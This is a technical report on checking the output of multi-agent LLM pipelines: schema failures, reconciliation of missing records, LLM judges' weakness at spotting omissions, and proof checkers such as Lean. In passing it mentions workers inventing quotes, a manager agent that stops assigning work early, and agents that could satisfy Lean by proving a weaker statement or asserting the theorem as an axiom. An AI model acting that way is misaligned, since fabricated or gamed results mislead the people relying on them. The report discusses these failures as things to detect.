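*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Amit Verma, 2026) tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models on runs of three steps, each with a schema given only in the prompt. When an output failed, the model got the error message and up to three more attempts. Of 3,997 attempts, 28.2% failed, but 948 of 973 runs still completed all three steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures. Among the other eight models, 9.3% of attempts failed.

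All of Haiku's first attempts failed because it put its JSON inside a code fence, the markers that set off code in Markdown. Across all models, only 48.0% of the fenced outputs were valid once Verma removed the fence. Most of the rest also broke a length limit, but the error message reported only that the JSON did not parse. Haiku received the length error only after it had dropped the fence and failed again. In all 24 cases where it used up its four attempts, the last attempt exceeded the length limit. In 23 of them, the first two attempts were fenced, so Haiku had received the length error only once before the final attempt. A validator should strip the fence, check what is left and report every problem at once. Verma didn't test whether this would save retries.

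Length limits that are too low can reject good outputs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 18 times by exceeding a length limit, often by a few dozen characters, and all 18 outputs passed when Verma rechecked them with higher limits. In the contract schema, a 250-character limit on `quote` could reject a long but good clause, or lead the worker to cut the part that changes the notice period. The prompt also needs to include every rule the output will be checked against. GPT-4o-mini's only incomplete run failed on a rule that wasn't in the prompt.

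### Rules that a schema can't express

A schema mostly checks fields one at a time. Many errors show up only when code compares two fields, or compares a record with the contract. Some of these comparisons are possible in JSON Schema, but they complicate the grammar, and a few lines of ordinary code do the same job:

```python
def find_problems(record, texts):
    number = record["contract_number"]
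    notice = record["notice_period"]
    if number not in texts:
        return ["this contract was not in the batch"]
    problems = []
    if notice["status"] == "found":
        if notice["days"] is None or not notice["quote"]:
            problems.append("the days or the quote are missing")
        elif tidy(notice["quote"]) not in tidy(texts[number]):
            problems.append("the quote is not in the contract")
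    elif notice["days"] is not None:
        problems.append("days has a value but the status is not found")
    return problems
```

`texts` holds the five contracts in the batch, and `tidy` evens out spaces, line breaks and quotation marks. The messages can go straight back to the worker. Searching only the contract with the matching number also catches some cases where a worker has swapped two records, though it can miss a swap when the text is a standard clause that appears in both contracts.

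The quote check is the most useful of these, but it has gaps. A quote such as "30 days" appears in almost any contract, so the brief should ask for the whole sentence. If the worker reads page images while the code searches a text version made by scanning software, a single misread letter causes a false alarm. A genuine quote may also come from the wrong clause, such as the one on notice for breach. Finding the quote shows that the worker didn't invent the sentence, but someone still has to decide whether it supports the number.

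Dates need two checks. A text pattern can require four digits, then two, then two, but it will accept 31 February. Code can check that the date exists and that it falls after the start of the contract. The company's table doesn't need the start date, but asking for it adds only one field and lets the code compare the two dates. Totals also need two checks. One of Anthropic's examples extracts an invoice for two widgets at $150 each and a $200 setup fee, with a total of $500. A schema would accept any number as the total, but code can add up the lines to check it.

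Amit Verma's pipeline checked outputs against four cross-field rules, such as requiring a stated count of entities to match the list, and the models never broke one. The pipeline applied these rules only to outputs that had passed the earlier checks, so the outputs most likely to break them may never have reached this step.

### Valid records with wrong values

Models return well-formed records much more reliably than correct ones. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema. The sources were 5,000 sets of encyclopedia passages, 209 scanned documents and 115 meeting recordings, all converted to text so that the test would not depend on vision or hearing. Depending on the model, 84.5% to 99.3% of outputs fitted the schema, but no model got more than 80.4% of the individual values right.

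GPT-5.4 had the most valid outputs, at 99.3%, and 79.8% of its values were correct. It got every value right in fewer than half of the records. In one meeting, the participants described a target market aged 15 to 35, and a model returned "25 to 35", which also fits the schema. Accuracy depended heavily on the source. The best score was 83.0% on encyclopedia passages, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meetings, where the transcripts were long.

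The strict scoring marked "United States" wrong where the reference answer was "American", and marked correct list entries wrong if they were in a different order. GPT-5.4 scored 86.9% on a softer measure that gave partial credit for shared words, so strictness explains only part of the gap. Singh and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning where they could, which a company reading contracts doesn't need to do, and newer models have since come out. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast for the 200 contracts, but the pattern held for every model tested.

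### Whether enforcement changes the answers

Constrained decoding might improve values by ruling out nonsense, or harm them by interfering with how the model works. Singh and colleagues compared three models on the meeting transcripts, with and without the provider enforcing the output format. With enforcement, the share of valid outputs rose by almost ten percentage points for two Gemini models and fell by six for GPT-5.4. The accuracy of the values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points.

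Ferguson and colleagues found a larger drop in validity when they ran six models on 35 PDFs. With the schema only in the prompt, 107 of the 210 outputs were valid, compared with 77 in the providers' constrained modes. A 31-field résumé schema explains most of the difference. It produced 26 valid outputs when it was only in the prompt, but every provider's constrained mode rejected it. A 369-field schema for financial filings produced no valid output either way.

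Their ten credit agreements, with 13 fields each, are closest to the contract table. Enforcement lowered GPT-5's share of correct fields from 86.9% to 70.0% and raised Gemini 3 Pro's from 84.6% to 88.5%. With a small schema, the effect seems to depend on the model. The rejected résumé schema is less worrying for a pipeline, because the error appears on the first request and the company can simplify the schema before sending out any contracts.

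The evidence on small models conflicts more sharply. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters short puzzles in arithmetic, logic and similar skills. Enforcing the schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. Outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. In a second test, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to fill in a calendar request. All its outputs were valid with or without enforcement, but enforcement lowered the share of correct requests from 91.5% to 48.0%. One request for a 30-minute meeting came back with a duration of 180 minutes.

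Chavan tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks and found that enforcing the output format mostly helped. Enforcement made every output valid, and the smallest Llama model's content accuracy rose from 77.1% to 98.6% with XGrammar. Much of the improvement came from fixing simple type errors, such as "$4.98" in a field that needed a number. Enforcement didn't ensure that a model completed a task or did it well. One task needed two tool calls, a search and an email, but the schema required only one, and Qwen3-0.6B never made the second. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls and received full marks, although the email's entire text was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." With only 14 tasks, one failure changes a model's validity rate by seven percentage points.

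Luv Verma's results on tool calls fall between the two. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every time, and adding a schema did not change their share of correct calls. For Qwen3-8B, the schema raised valid calls from 84.5% to 100% and correct calls from 52.0% to 57.5%. The small gain in correct calls probably came from calls that were already right but badly formatted.

The table compares these results. Each study measured correctness in its own way, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

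| Study and test | Valid: schema in prompt only | Valid: schema enforced | Correct: schema in prompt only | Correct: schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues: Gemini 2.5 Flash, meetings | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Singh and colleagues: GPT-5.4, meetings | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Ferguson and colleagues: six models, PDFs | 51% | 37% | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Ray: three small models, puzzles | 61.5% | 100% | 19.7% | 11.0% |
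| Ray: Qwen2.5-1.5B, calendar | 100% | 100% | 91.5% | 48.0% |
| Chavan: Llama-3.2-1B, mixed tasks | 78.6% | 100% | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Luv Verma: Llama-3.1-8B, tool calls | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Luv Verma: Qwen3-8B, tool calls | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% |

### Why the studies disagree

Nguyen and colleagues think that much of the reported harm comes from unfair comparisons. Earlier studies often compared a model that reasoned freely with one that had to reason inside a JSON field, so the prompt and format changed along with the mask. Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models with the mask on and off, keeping the prompt and format the same. The masked models matched or beat the unmasked ones. The largest gains, of up to 17.4%, came from rules that narrowed the answer itself, such as allowing only four-letter answers in a task that joins the last letters of four names.

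This doesn't settle the matter, because Luv Verma also separated the request for JSON from its enforcement and got a different result. On 200 school-level maths problems, asking for JSON changed accuracy by a few points in either direction. Enforcing it then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Enforcement may lower accuracy because a model only asked for JSON can still write out its working first, while a grammar that applies from the first token prevents this. The formula from Nguyen and colleagues assumes that the reasoning stays the same, so it wouldn't cover such a case.

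Ray's calendar result is harder to explain. If a model's outputs always fit the grammar without masking, the mask has almost nothing to remove and should barely change them, as in Luv Verma's tool calls. Perhaps the grammar forbade something the validator accepted, such as different spacing or a different order of fields. In 102 of the 104 failures, only the duration was wrong. It was the only field that had to be an integer, which suggests a problem with how the software handled that field. Ray also found that another model's accuracy changed when he switched serving engines.

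Some of the disagreement comes from the scoring. In Ray's puzzles, 19.7% of the answers were correct without enforcement, but many of them were in broken JSON that no program could use. With enforcement, the share of answers that were both correct and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. Nguyen and colleagues count unusable answers as wrong, so they would have seen almost no harm here. For the contract pipeline, the larger change is the rise in valid but wrong outputs, which go into the table without triggering the retry that a broken record would.

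The studies agree more on having models solve the problem before formatting the answer. In a small follow-up test by Ray, models that worked in this order got 40.7% of answers correct, compared with 26.8% when the schema allowed only the answer. A schema with room for a short explanation scored 36.5%, which gives some support for putting `quote` before `days`. An agent built on the Claude Agent SDK can follow this order anyway, because it reads and reasons before it calls `StructuredOutput`.

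Enforcing the output format is most useful when a model can't produce it unaided. In *Lot Machine* (2026), a study of auction catalogues, most models extracted data slightly better with enforcement, but compressed models running on local machines produced no valid JSON without it. A company using a large hosted model can more easily choose whether to enforce the format. It could test extraction with and without enforcement on 20 contracts whose details it already knows, counting wrong values as well as invalid records.

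### What a schema catches and what it passes

The examples in this table are invented and assume the contract schema above, with a text pattern for dates.

| Failure | Result of schema validation | A check that can find it |
|---|---|---|
| The record breaks off in the middle | Caught | Schema validation |
| The `supplier` field is missing | Caught | Schema validation |
| `days` contains "see clause 14" | Caught | Schema validation |
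| `status` contains "n/a" | Caught | Schema validation |
| The end date is 31 February | Passes | A calendar check in code |
| The contract ends before it starts | Passes | A comparison of the two dates |
| `status` is "found" but `days` is null | Passes | A comparison of the two fields |
| The record has the number of a contract in another batch | Passes | A comparison with the batch list |
| The worker returns four records for five contracts | Passes | Reconciliation |
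| The worker invented the quote | Passes | A search of the contract text |
| The quote is real but comes from the clause on breach | Passes | A verifier that reads the clause |
| `days` is 30 and the contract says 90 | Passes | A verifier that reads the contract |
| `status` is "not_stated" but the contract has a notice clause | Passes | A verifier that reads the contract |

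## Detecting missing work

Schema validation checks only the records that workers return. The manager can find missing records by comparing the returned contract numbers with the list of files the company numbered before dividing the task. This comparison is exact and takes almost no compute. A worker may also leave a clause out of an otherwise valid record. No list of clauses exists yet, so the pipeline has to build one by reading every contract again, and the best methods measured so far still miss more than half of the omissions.

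### Comparing numbers instead of counting

Reconciliation compares two sets. Call the contract numbers on the company's list S and the numbers on the returned records R. The missing contracts are the set difference

S \ R

or everything in S that isn't in R. Swapping the two gives R \ S, the records whose number isn't on the list, perhaps because a worker copied it wrongly.

Counting can't replace this. Suppose the 40 workers in the invented example return 200 records, five each, but contracts 34, 118 and 162 are absent and contracts 33, 117 and 161 each appear twice. The grand total is right, the total for every batch is right, and every record fits the schema. The set difference still finds the three missing contracts, and a few lines of code can look for repeats at the same time:

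```python
from collections import Counter

def reconcile(expected, records):
    returned = Counter(r["contract_number"] for r in records)
    missing = set(expected) - set(returned)
    unexpected = set(returned) - set(expected)
    repeated = {n for n, times in returned.items() if times > 1}
    return missing, unexpected, repeated
```

If worker 7 returns two records numbered 33, it may have written the record for contract 33 twice, or it may have read contract 34 and put the wrong number on it. Programs often store records by contract number, so a later record overwrites an earlier one with the same number. If the worker misnumbered contract 34, the table would then show that contract's terms for contract 33. The safe response is to redo both contracts. Repeats also arise when the manager stops waiting for a slow worker, starts a replacement and then receives both results.

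`expected` has to be the company's own list of 200 contracts. If it were built from the briefs the manager sent, the comparison would miss any batch the manager never sent. Repeating the comparison after every step that can lose records, including validation and the merge, shows which step lost them. At the end, every contract should be either in the table or on a list of failures, and the two should total 200.

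### How work goes missing

A worker that crashes usually leaves a trace, but the script can erase it. According to Anthropic's documentation, an `agent()` call in Claude Code's dynamic workflows returns `null`, JavaScript's empty value, if somebody stops the worker or it hits an unrecoverable API error. If a worker's output stops arriving, the worker restarts from the same prompt, up to five times. If the sixth attempt also stalls, a worker started through `parallel()` or `pipeline()` leaves a `null` too.

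The documentation includes a sample script that checks a web application's files for missing login checks, with one worker per file. Its last line, `return audits.filter(Boolean)`, drops every `null` from the results because a later step that expects a record may fail on an empty value. But the script doesn't report what it dropped. If workers 12 and 31 died in the contract pipeline, the same line would leave 190 good records and no error.

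Losses like these can also come in groups. When a run has no interactive session, workers that hit the account's usage limit fail instead of waiting for it to reset. If that happened after 32 of the 40 workers had finished, the last eight batches, 40 contracts in all, could be lost. If the company had sorted its files by date, those might be the 40 newest.

`pipeline()` keeps each `null` in its slot, so the position shows which batch failed. The script only has to look before it filters:

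```javascript
const results = await pipeline(batches, b => agent(b.brief, { schema }))
const lost = batches.filter((b, i) => results[i] === null)
const records = results.filter(Boolean).flatMap(r => r.records)
return { records, lost: lost.flatMap(b => b.contracts) }
```

This list contains only the contracts assigned to workers that failed. If a worker returns four records for five contracts, the skipped contract isn't on the list, so the script still needs to compute the set difference. With both, the company can tell whether a contract is missing because its worker failed or because the worker returned results but skipped it.

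Truncation can be hard to detect. JSON cut off at the token limit usually has an unclosed bracket, so it fails to parse and the manager can detect the problem. In a format with one record per line, an output cut off at the end of a line is still valid, even if it contains three records instead of five. Some libraries also repair truncated JSON by closing the brackets, which hides the missing records. Model APIs generally report why an output ended, so the manager can reject any output that hit the limit, even if it parses.

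Inputs can be cut off too. Suppose a file tool returns only the first 20 pages of contract 34, and the liability cap is on page 26. The worker reports that the contract has no cap, and the record passes reconciliation because it has the right contract number. Code can catch this by comparing the length of the text the worker received with the length of the file.

A model acting as manager may also stop assigning work too early, as in the security review that ended after 35 of 50 items. For jobs of unknown size, Anthropic suggests a loop that keeps starting workers until a stop condition holds, such as a round with no new findings, instead of a fixed number of passes. The company knows how many contracts it has, so it can use a firmer condition. Code can keep the loop going until every contract in S has either a record or an entry in the failure log, even if the manager tries to stop sooner.

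Verifiers can also fail before returning a verdict. Code that keeps every record without an objection will then accept the unchecked record, while code that drops every record without an approval will discard it. Claude Code's built-in research workflow, `/deep-research`, lists a claim as unverified rather than refuted in its final report when a rate limit or an API error stops its verifiers from checking the claim.

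### Rerunning what is missing

*Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete procedure for finding and redoing missing items. In the study, models labeled the emotion and moral theme of each relevant sentence in 57,954 school essays, which total roughly 840,000 sentences.

1. It sent out batches of 30 sentences, five batches at a time, and allowed each model call up to three retries.
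2. It accepted a batch only if the output had one row per sentence, the right number of fields, sentence numbers in the same order as the input, labels from a fixed list and confidence scores between 0 and 1.
3. It wrote each accepted batch to the results file immediately, so that an interruption would lose little.
4. After the full run, it subtracted the sentences in the results file from those in the input file.
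5. It sent the missing sentences out again and recalculated the difference after each round, until nothing was missing.
6. If a batch in a rerun still failed after all its retries, the pipeline split it into smaller batches, down to single sentences. A sentence that failed on its own went into a log as a final failure, and later rounds skipped it.

Splitting a batch helps because one bad item can block the whole batch. If each split halves the batch, five splits can isolate one bad sentence among 30. Splitting also shortens each output, which makes truncation less likely. In the contract pipeline, an unreadable scan of contract 34 might make worker 7's output fail repeatedly. Splitting the batch would recover the other four contracts and leave contract 34 for a person. The number of rounds to allow before giving up depends on cost and is a matter for repair.

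These checks only work if each item has a unique key. Wang and colleagues numbered sentences within each essay, so thousands of sentences shared the same number, and they used the essay number and sentence number together as the key. A company whose regional offices each number their contracts from 1 would need to combine the office and contract number, or a record from one office could make another office's contract look finished.

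This pipeline could still lose work in two places. A model first decided which sentences were relevant, so any sentence it wrongly rejected was never in the set that the pipeline tried to complete. The final failures are also easy to overlook. The researchers described each essay by dividing the number of sentences with each label by the total number of sentences, so a sentence in the failure log counts the same as one with no emotion. Their description of the procedure doesn't include the number of failed sentences, which may have been very small. In the contract table, a failed contract should keep its row, marked to show that its terms are unknown, because a search for contracts that expire this quarter would otherwise skip it.

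### Omissions inside a valid record

Records can still be incomplete when all 200 numbers are present. The schema defines the fixed fields, so a worker that finds no liability cap has to write `not_stated`. Code can count how often each worker does that. If 4% of all records have `not_stated` for the cap but worker 23 writes it for all five of its contracts, somebody should look at that batch, though the contracts may all come from one supplier that doesn't include a cap.

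Missing work is harder to detect in an open-ended field. Suppose the company adds a field for any term that could cost it money. If there are five such terms and a worker returns only three of them, the field is still filled, and nothing in the record shows that two are missing.

Asking a model to compare the contract with the record and report what is missing may be unreliable, because in 2025 models did poorly at finding omissions even under easy conditions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by giving them an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, then asking which lines were missing. The 4,302 tasks used poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub, and a simple program that compares the two texts would solve them. The score was F1, which combines the share of missing lines a model found with the share of its answers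 that were right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2%, and no model exceeded 40.0% on the code changes.

The researchers also tested three of the models on the reverse task, finding added lines. All three scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes. This probably exaggerates how much easier additions are to find than omissions, because the added lines came from Harry Potter and were conspicuous among code changes. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is more worrying for a pipeline that mostly works.

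Newer models may well do better on these tasks, but there's no reason to ask even a very good model to check 200 contract numbers for gaps when a set difference gives the exact answer.

### Judges and missing facts

Omissions are harder to detect in a contract record than in a poem with missing lines, because there is no complete record to compare it with and even a perfect record leaves out most of the contract. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a similar problem in medicine, where AI scribes draft notes from consultations between doctors and patients. They gave the transcript and the note to a judge, a model that evaluates another model's output, and had it assess the note.

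The researchers needed test notes that were certain to lack a particular fact, and these were hard to make. They first checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. So they listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the note against the list, and then removed a single fact. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the note, and 44% of the attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed, mostly because some mention of it remained or the note no longer read naturally. The final set had 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a flawed version of it. The flawed note lacked a fact in 298 pairs and had an added or altered fact in the other 202.

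The researchers compared eight judge designs, made by combining three two-way choices. The judge checked either only whether the transcript supported everything in the note, or also whether the note left out anything important. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. The researchers asked it either once or eight times.

The first measure was how often a judge rated the flawed note below the clean version, with a tie counting as half. Guessing would give 0.50. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

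In real use, each note must be flagged or passed without a twin to compare it with. The two yes-or-no designs that asked about missing content flagged 40% and 42% of the notes with an omission, but they also flagged 32% of the complete notes. The strongest scoring design flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones. These results are barely better than flagging notes at random.

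Fox and colleagues then tried to improve the judges without changing the task. More votes, different answer formats and an automatic search for better prompts mostly changed how many notes the judges flagged, without making the flags more reliable. One change of wording did help the judge that the researchers use in production, which had been instructed that omissions are not errors. Deleting that instruction made no improvement, but replacing it with an explicit instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16.4% to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%.

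All these judges used one GPT-family model with reasoning turned off. With a Gemini-family model, two of the designs scored about 0.95 on added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions, so the gap remained. But one of those two flagged about 20% of notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 0.9% to 3.6%, which none of the designs achieved with the GPT model. The improvement may come from the Gemini model itself or from its reasoning, which the researchers couldn't turn off. A company's own judge may not match either the worst or the best of these results.

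### Why an absence is hard to find

A judge can check a possible invented fact by quoting it and looking for support in the transcript. With an omission there is no text to quote, so the judge has to identify what the note should include, which means redoing part of the original work, and then check whether the note includes it.

Fu and colleagues suggest that attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on other parts of its input, adds to the problem. It gives weight to tokens that are present, and a deleted line has no tokens. When they marked each gap with the words "missing line", Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%. These gains fit their explanation but don't prove it, because the markers also showed where the gaps were. A pipeline can't add such markers without first locating the gaps.

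The same difficulty appears outside medical notes. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models review answer keys, which list every acceptable answer to a question, after adding wrong answers to some keys and removing correct answers from others. The models caught the added answers six to seven times as often as the omissions. On keys with a mechanical rule, such as all words in a list that contain a double letter, the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 30 percentage points for added answers. For omissions the margin was 9 points, small enough to be chance. On lists of synonyms, the false-alarm rate for omissions exceeded the detection rate by 27 points, but some of those alarms may have been right because the dictionary behind the lists is incomplete.

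Answer keys that models write also tend to be too short. In a deployment with 43,227 scored items, the keys wrongly omitted about ten answers for every one they wrongly included, according to models' own assessments. A review that deletes doubtful answers will make such a key even shorter. A verifier that looked only for false entries would likewise shorten the list of costly terms in the contract table.

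Chen and colleagues also found that models judge candidates better than they list them. Given the same 15 words and rule both times, Qwen2.5-72B reached an F1 of 0.77 when it judged each word separately and 0.48 when it listed all the matching words at once. These models answered without reasoning, and reasoning can close the gap. It raised GPT-5.1's F1 for listing from 0.67 to 0.98, about level with its judging. Smaller models could also write the rule as a short program almost perfectly. Code should therefore do the listing wherever a mechanical rule exists, but there is no such rule for a request like "terms that could cost us money".

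### Listing the facts and checking each one

If models are better at judging a given candidate than at noticing a gap, it makes sense to give them candidates. Fox and colleagues asked a series of questions about particular facts instead of asking whether anything was missing.

1. A model reads the transcript and lists the facts that matter medically. It never sees the note, so the note can't influence the list.
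2. An audit drops unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the others by importance. On average, 38 of 39 facts remained.
3. A model checks each fact against the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent. It then takes a second look at any fact it marked absent.
4. Code flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The last step uses the individual verdicts instead of averaging them, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average. Complete notes scored 95.3% and notes with an omission scored 92.9%. In a test on 151 pairs, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Using the same verdicts, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

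The researchers found their other method, which needs only one call, by accident. Their automatic prompt search had produced a prompt instructing the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check them one by one. It performed badly because the judge had no reasoning budget in which to follow the instruction. With the same prompt and a large reasoning budget, the judge gave nearly all complete notes 10 out of 10, so any lower score could be used to flag a note as possibly incomplete.

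The table compares these methods with three of the eight original designs on the main set of 495 pairs. The pairwise score is how often a method rated the flawed note below its clean twin, and guessing would score 0.50. The single-call method's flags come from a majority vote of three runs.

| Method | Pairwise score: added or altered content | Pairwise score: omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
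|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks support only, yes or no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Checks support and completeness, yes or no, asked once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Checks support and completeness, score, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline with a verdict for each fact | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single call that lists and checks facts | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

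The pipeline cost $0.45 a note and the single call $0.046. The pipeline identifies the missing fact and its importance, while the single call returns only a number, so a person who gets a 9 still has to read the transcript to find out what is wrong.

A list alone accounts for only part of the improvement. On the same 151 pairs, an ordinary judge scored 0.570 on omissions. It scored 0.634 when its prompt included the audited list but still asked for one overall score. A simpler version of the pipeline, which asked for a separate present-or-absent verdict on every fact, scored 0.786. More thinking time raised the ordinary judge's score only to 0.670. For the contracts, pasting a checklist into the verifier's prompt therefore isn't enough, and the schema should require an answer for each entry.

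### Limits of the method

The better of the two methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with an omission. Both did better on critical facts, where the pipeline caught 39.7% and the single call 58.9%. Suppose that 20 of the company's 200 records lack an important term and that the checks work as well on contracts as on notes. Both assumptions are invented. The pipeline would flag about ten records, five of them rightly, and miss 15 omissions. The single call would flag about 18 records, seven of them rightly, and miss 13. Either method would be a reasonable way to choose which records a person should reread first, but neither would justify calling the unflagged records complete.

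Thresholds also need to be reset for each kind of document. When Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a known omission and 22.4% of the others. The single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the other notes were surely incomplete too, since real notes leave out many things, so 22.4% and 44.2% are upper limits on the false-alarm rates. With a new threshold, the single call detected 32.2% of the known omissions with 5.2% false alarms. The pipeline's explanations carried over to these notes better than its rates did. It flagged 45 of the notes with a known omission, and in 34 of them it named the fact that earlier reviewers had found missing, judged by rough word matching.

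Both methods almost always failed when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared somewhere else in the note. Of the 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single call flagged four. Less information is lost in these cases, but someone who looks only under the right heading won't find the fact.

The pipeline is also weak at finding invented facts, scoring 0.661, because an invention doesn't make any fact on the list go missing. The pipeline therefore needs a separate check for false content.

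The test may favour the pipeline, because the researchers built both by listing facts from transcripts. A cruder method in the same study provides some evidence against this. It used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, and its fact-by-fact scores ordered the omission pairs about as well as the pipeline's did. A doctor also sided with the pipeline on all ten sampled notes where it disagreed with the best ordinary judge, though the doctor was one of the paper's authors. There is still no independent set of omissions, labelled by outside clinicians, for testing the methods.

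All of these figures depend on what counts as an omission. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 565 notes from three commercial scribes, classed 23.1% of the confirmed errors as omissions, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits. Much of that spread could come from the reviewers' standards. On a sample of suspected errors of all kinds, changing only the reviewing model's instruction from strict to lenient raised the share it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. If a brief asks for "important terms" without defining them, the worker and the checker may apply different standards, and many of the resulting flags will be disagreements about the definition.

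### The method on one contract

Suppose the company's new field, `costly_terms`, covers any term that commits the company to a payment or makes leaving expensive. Worker 7 returns three terms for contract 31, an invented software licence: a minimum spend, interest on late payments and a termination fee. All three are correct and the record is valid.

A separate call now reads contract 31 without seeing the record. It lists every term that fits the definition, with its clause number and a grade for importance. Another call must then check this list against the `costly_terms` field and mark each term as present or absent.

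| Term listed from the contract | Clause | Importance | In `costly_terms`? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spend of €50,000 a year | 4 | Critical | Present |
| Price rises by 6% every January | 5 | Critical | Absent |
| Interest of 8% on late payments | 6 | Supporting | Present |
| Renews for 24 months unless the company objects by 30 September | 12 | Critical | Absent |
| Termination fee of €20,000 | 13 | Critical | Present |
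| €40 charge for paper invoices | 15 | Minor | Absent |

The record fails because two critical terms are absent. The manager can send worker 7 back to clauses 5 and 12, which is more useful than telling it that something may be missing. The manager should have the worker reread the clauses instead of just copying the terms into the record, because the list may also be wrong.

The missing charge for paper invoices doesn't trigger a flag, and the company should probably leave it that way. When Fox and colleagues flagged notes for missing supporting facts as well as missing critical ones, detection rose to 59.0%, but 35.7% of complete notes were also flagged.

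The renewal term shows why the checker should see only one field. Worker 7's quote for the end date might well include the words "and renews for successive periods of 24 months". A checker that read the whole record could mark the renewal as present, even though a person reading the costly terms wouldn't see it. Fox and colleagues propose checking notes section by section for the same reason, but they haven't tested it.

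Making the lists means reading all 200 contracts again, which takes another 1.6 million tokens. The check itself uses few tokens because it needs only the list and one field of the record. A company that didn't want to pay to reread every contract could reread only those with its largest suppliers.

But if the call that makes the list overlooks clause 12, the check will find nothing wrong with a record that omits it. The evidence on this risk is mixed. In the medical study, the extraction step recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down for the same consultations, counting only the lists that passed a check. In the answer-key results, however, models often listed less than they could recognise, at least without reasoning. Having a different model make the list would help, since two copies of one model are more likely to overlook the same clause.

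Code can also detect skipped clauses. If contract 31 has 24 numbered clauses, the schema can require 24 entries, each with either the costly terms in that clause or the word "none". A set difference on the clause numbers then finds any clause the model skipped, just as it finds missing contracts. Chen and colleagues tried something similar when they gave models a checkbox for every word instead of asking for a free list. Qwen2.5-14B's F1 rose from 0.40 to 0.53, but it reached 0.76 when it judged the words one at a time. So the company might do better with a separate question for each clause of its most valuable contracts. A model can still write "none" beside a clause that raises the price every January, and only a verifier that reads the clause can find that error.

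## Checking whether complete outputs are correct

Suppose all 200 records come back and fit the schema, but the record for contract 33 lists a 30-day notice period instead of the contract's 90 days. Finding this error requires a verifier. The table lists four kinds of verifier, roughly from strongest to weakest. The token counts are for the invented contracts, at 8,000 tokens each.

| Verifier | Extra contract text to read | Errors it lets through |
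|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or test suite | None, but somebody has to write the exact statement or the tests | A right answer to the wrong question, and faults that no test covers |
| Comparison with the source | 1.6 million tokens | Misreadings that worker and verifier share, and gaps in the source |
| A second model told to refute the answer | 1.6 million tokens or more | Faults that the model never suspects |
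| Agreement among three workers | 3.2 million tokens | Any error that most of the workers make |

### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete Lean proof of the theorem, which says no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days, with occasional directions from one researcher. It rests on 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong (an invented rate), the chance that all were right would be only about 5%.

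Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second run with one lead agent and 999 helpers. They received 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), along with the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the September proof. Each agent checked its work with Lean's tools and submitted it to a shared repository, where a grader checked it again. The team finished in 28.7 hours. It used a third as many output tokens as the first run, and its proof was a seventh as long. The lemmas and milestones gave it a head start, so its time isn't directly comparable with the first run's.

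With a checker like this, nobody has to decide which of the 999 helpers to trust. Lean rejects faulty proofs, so an agent can build on another agent's lemma without rereading its proof. Mistakes waste time but don't reach the final theorem. The checker doesn't organise the work, though, and the first attempts at the September proof failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project.

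Lean also doesn't check whether the statement proved is the intended one. An agent could prove a weaker theorem, or add the theorem as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. Anthropic therefore used a separate program to compare the final statement with the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean doesn't measure the quality of the code either. Anthropic notes that most of the September code is machine-written and not yet acceptable for inclusion in Mathlib.

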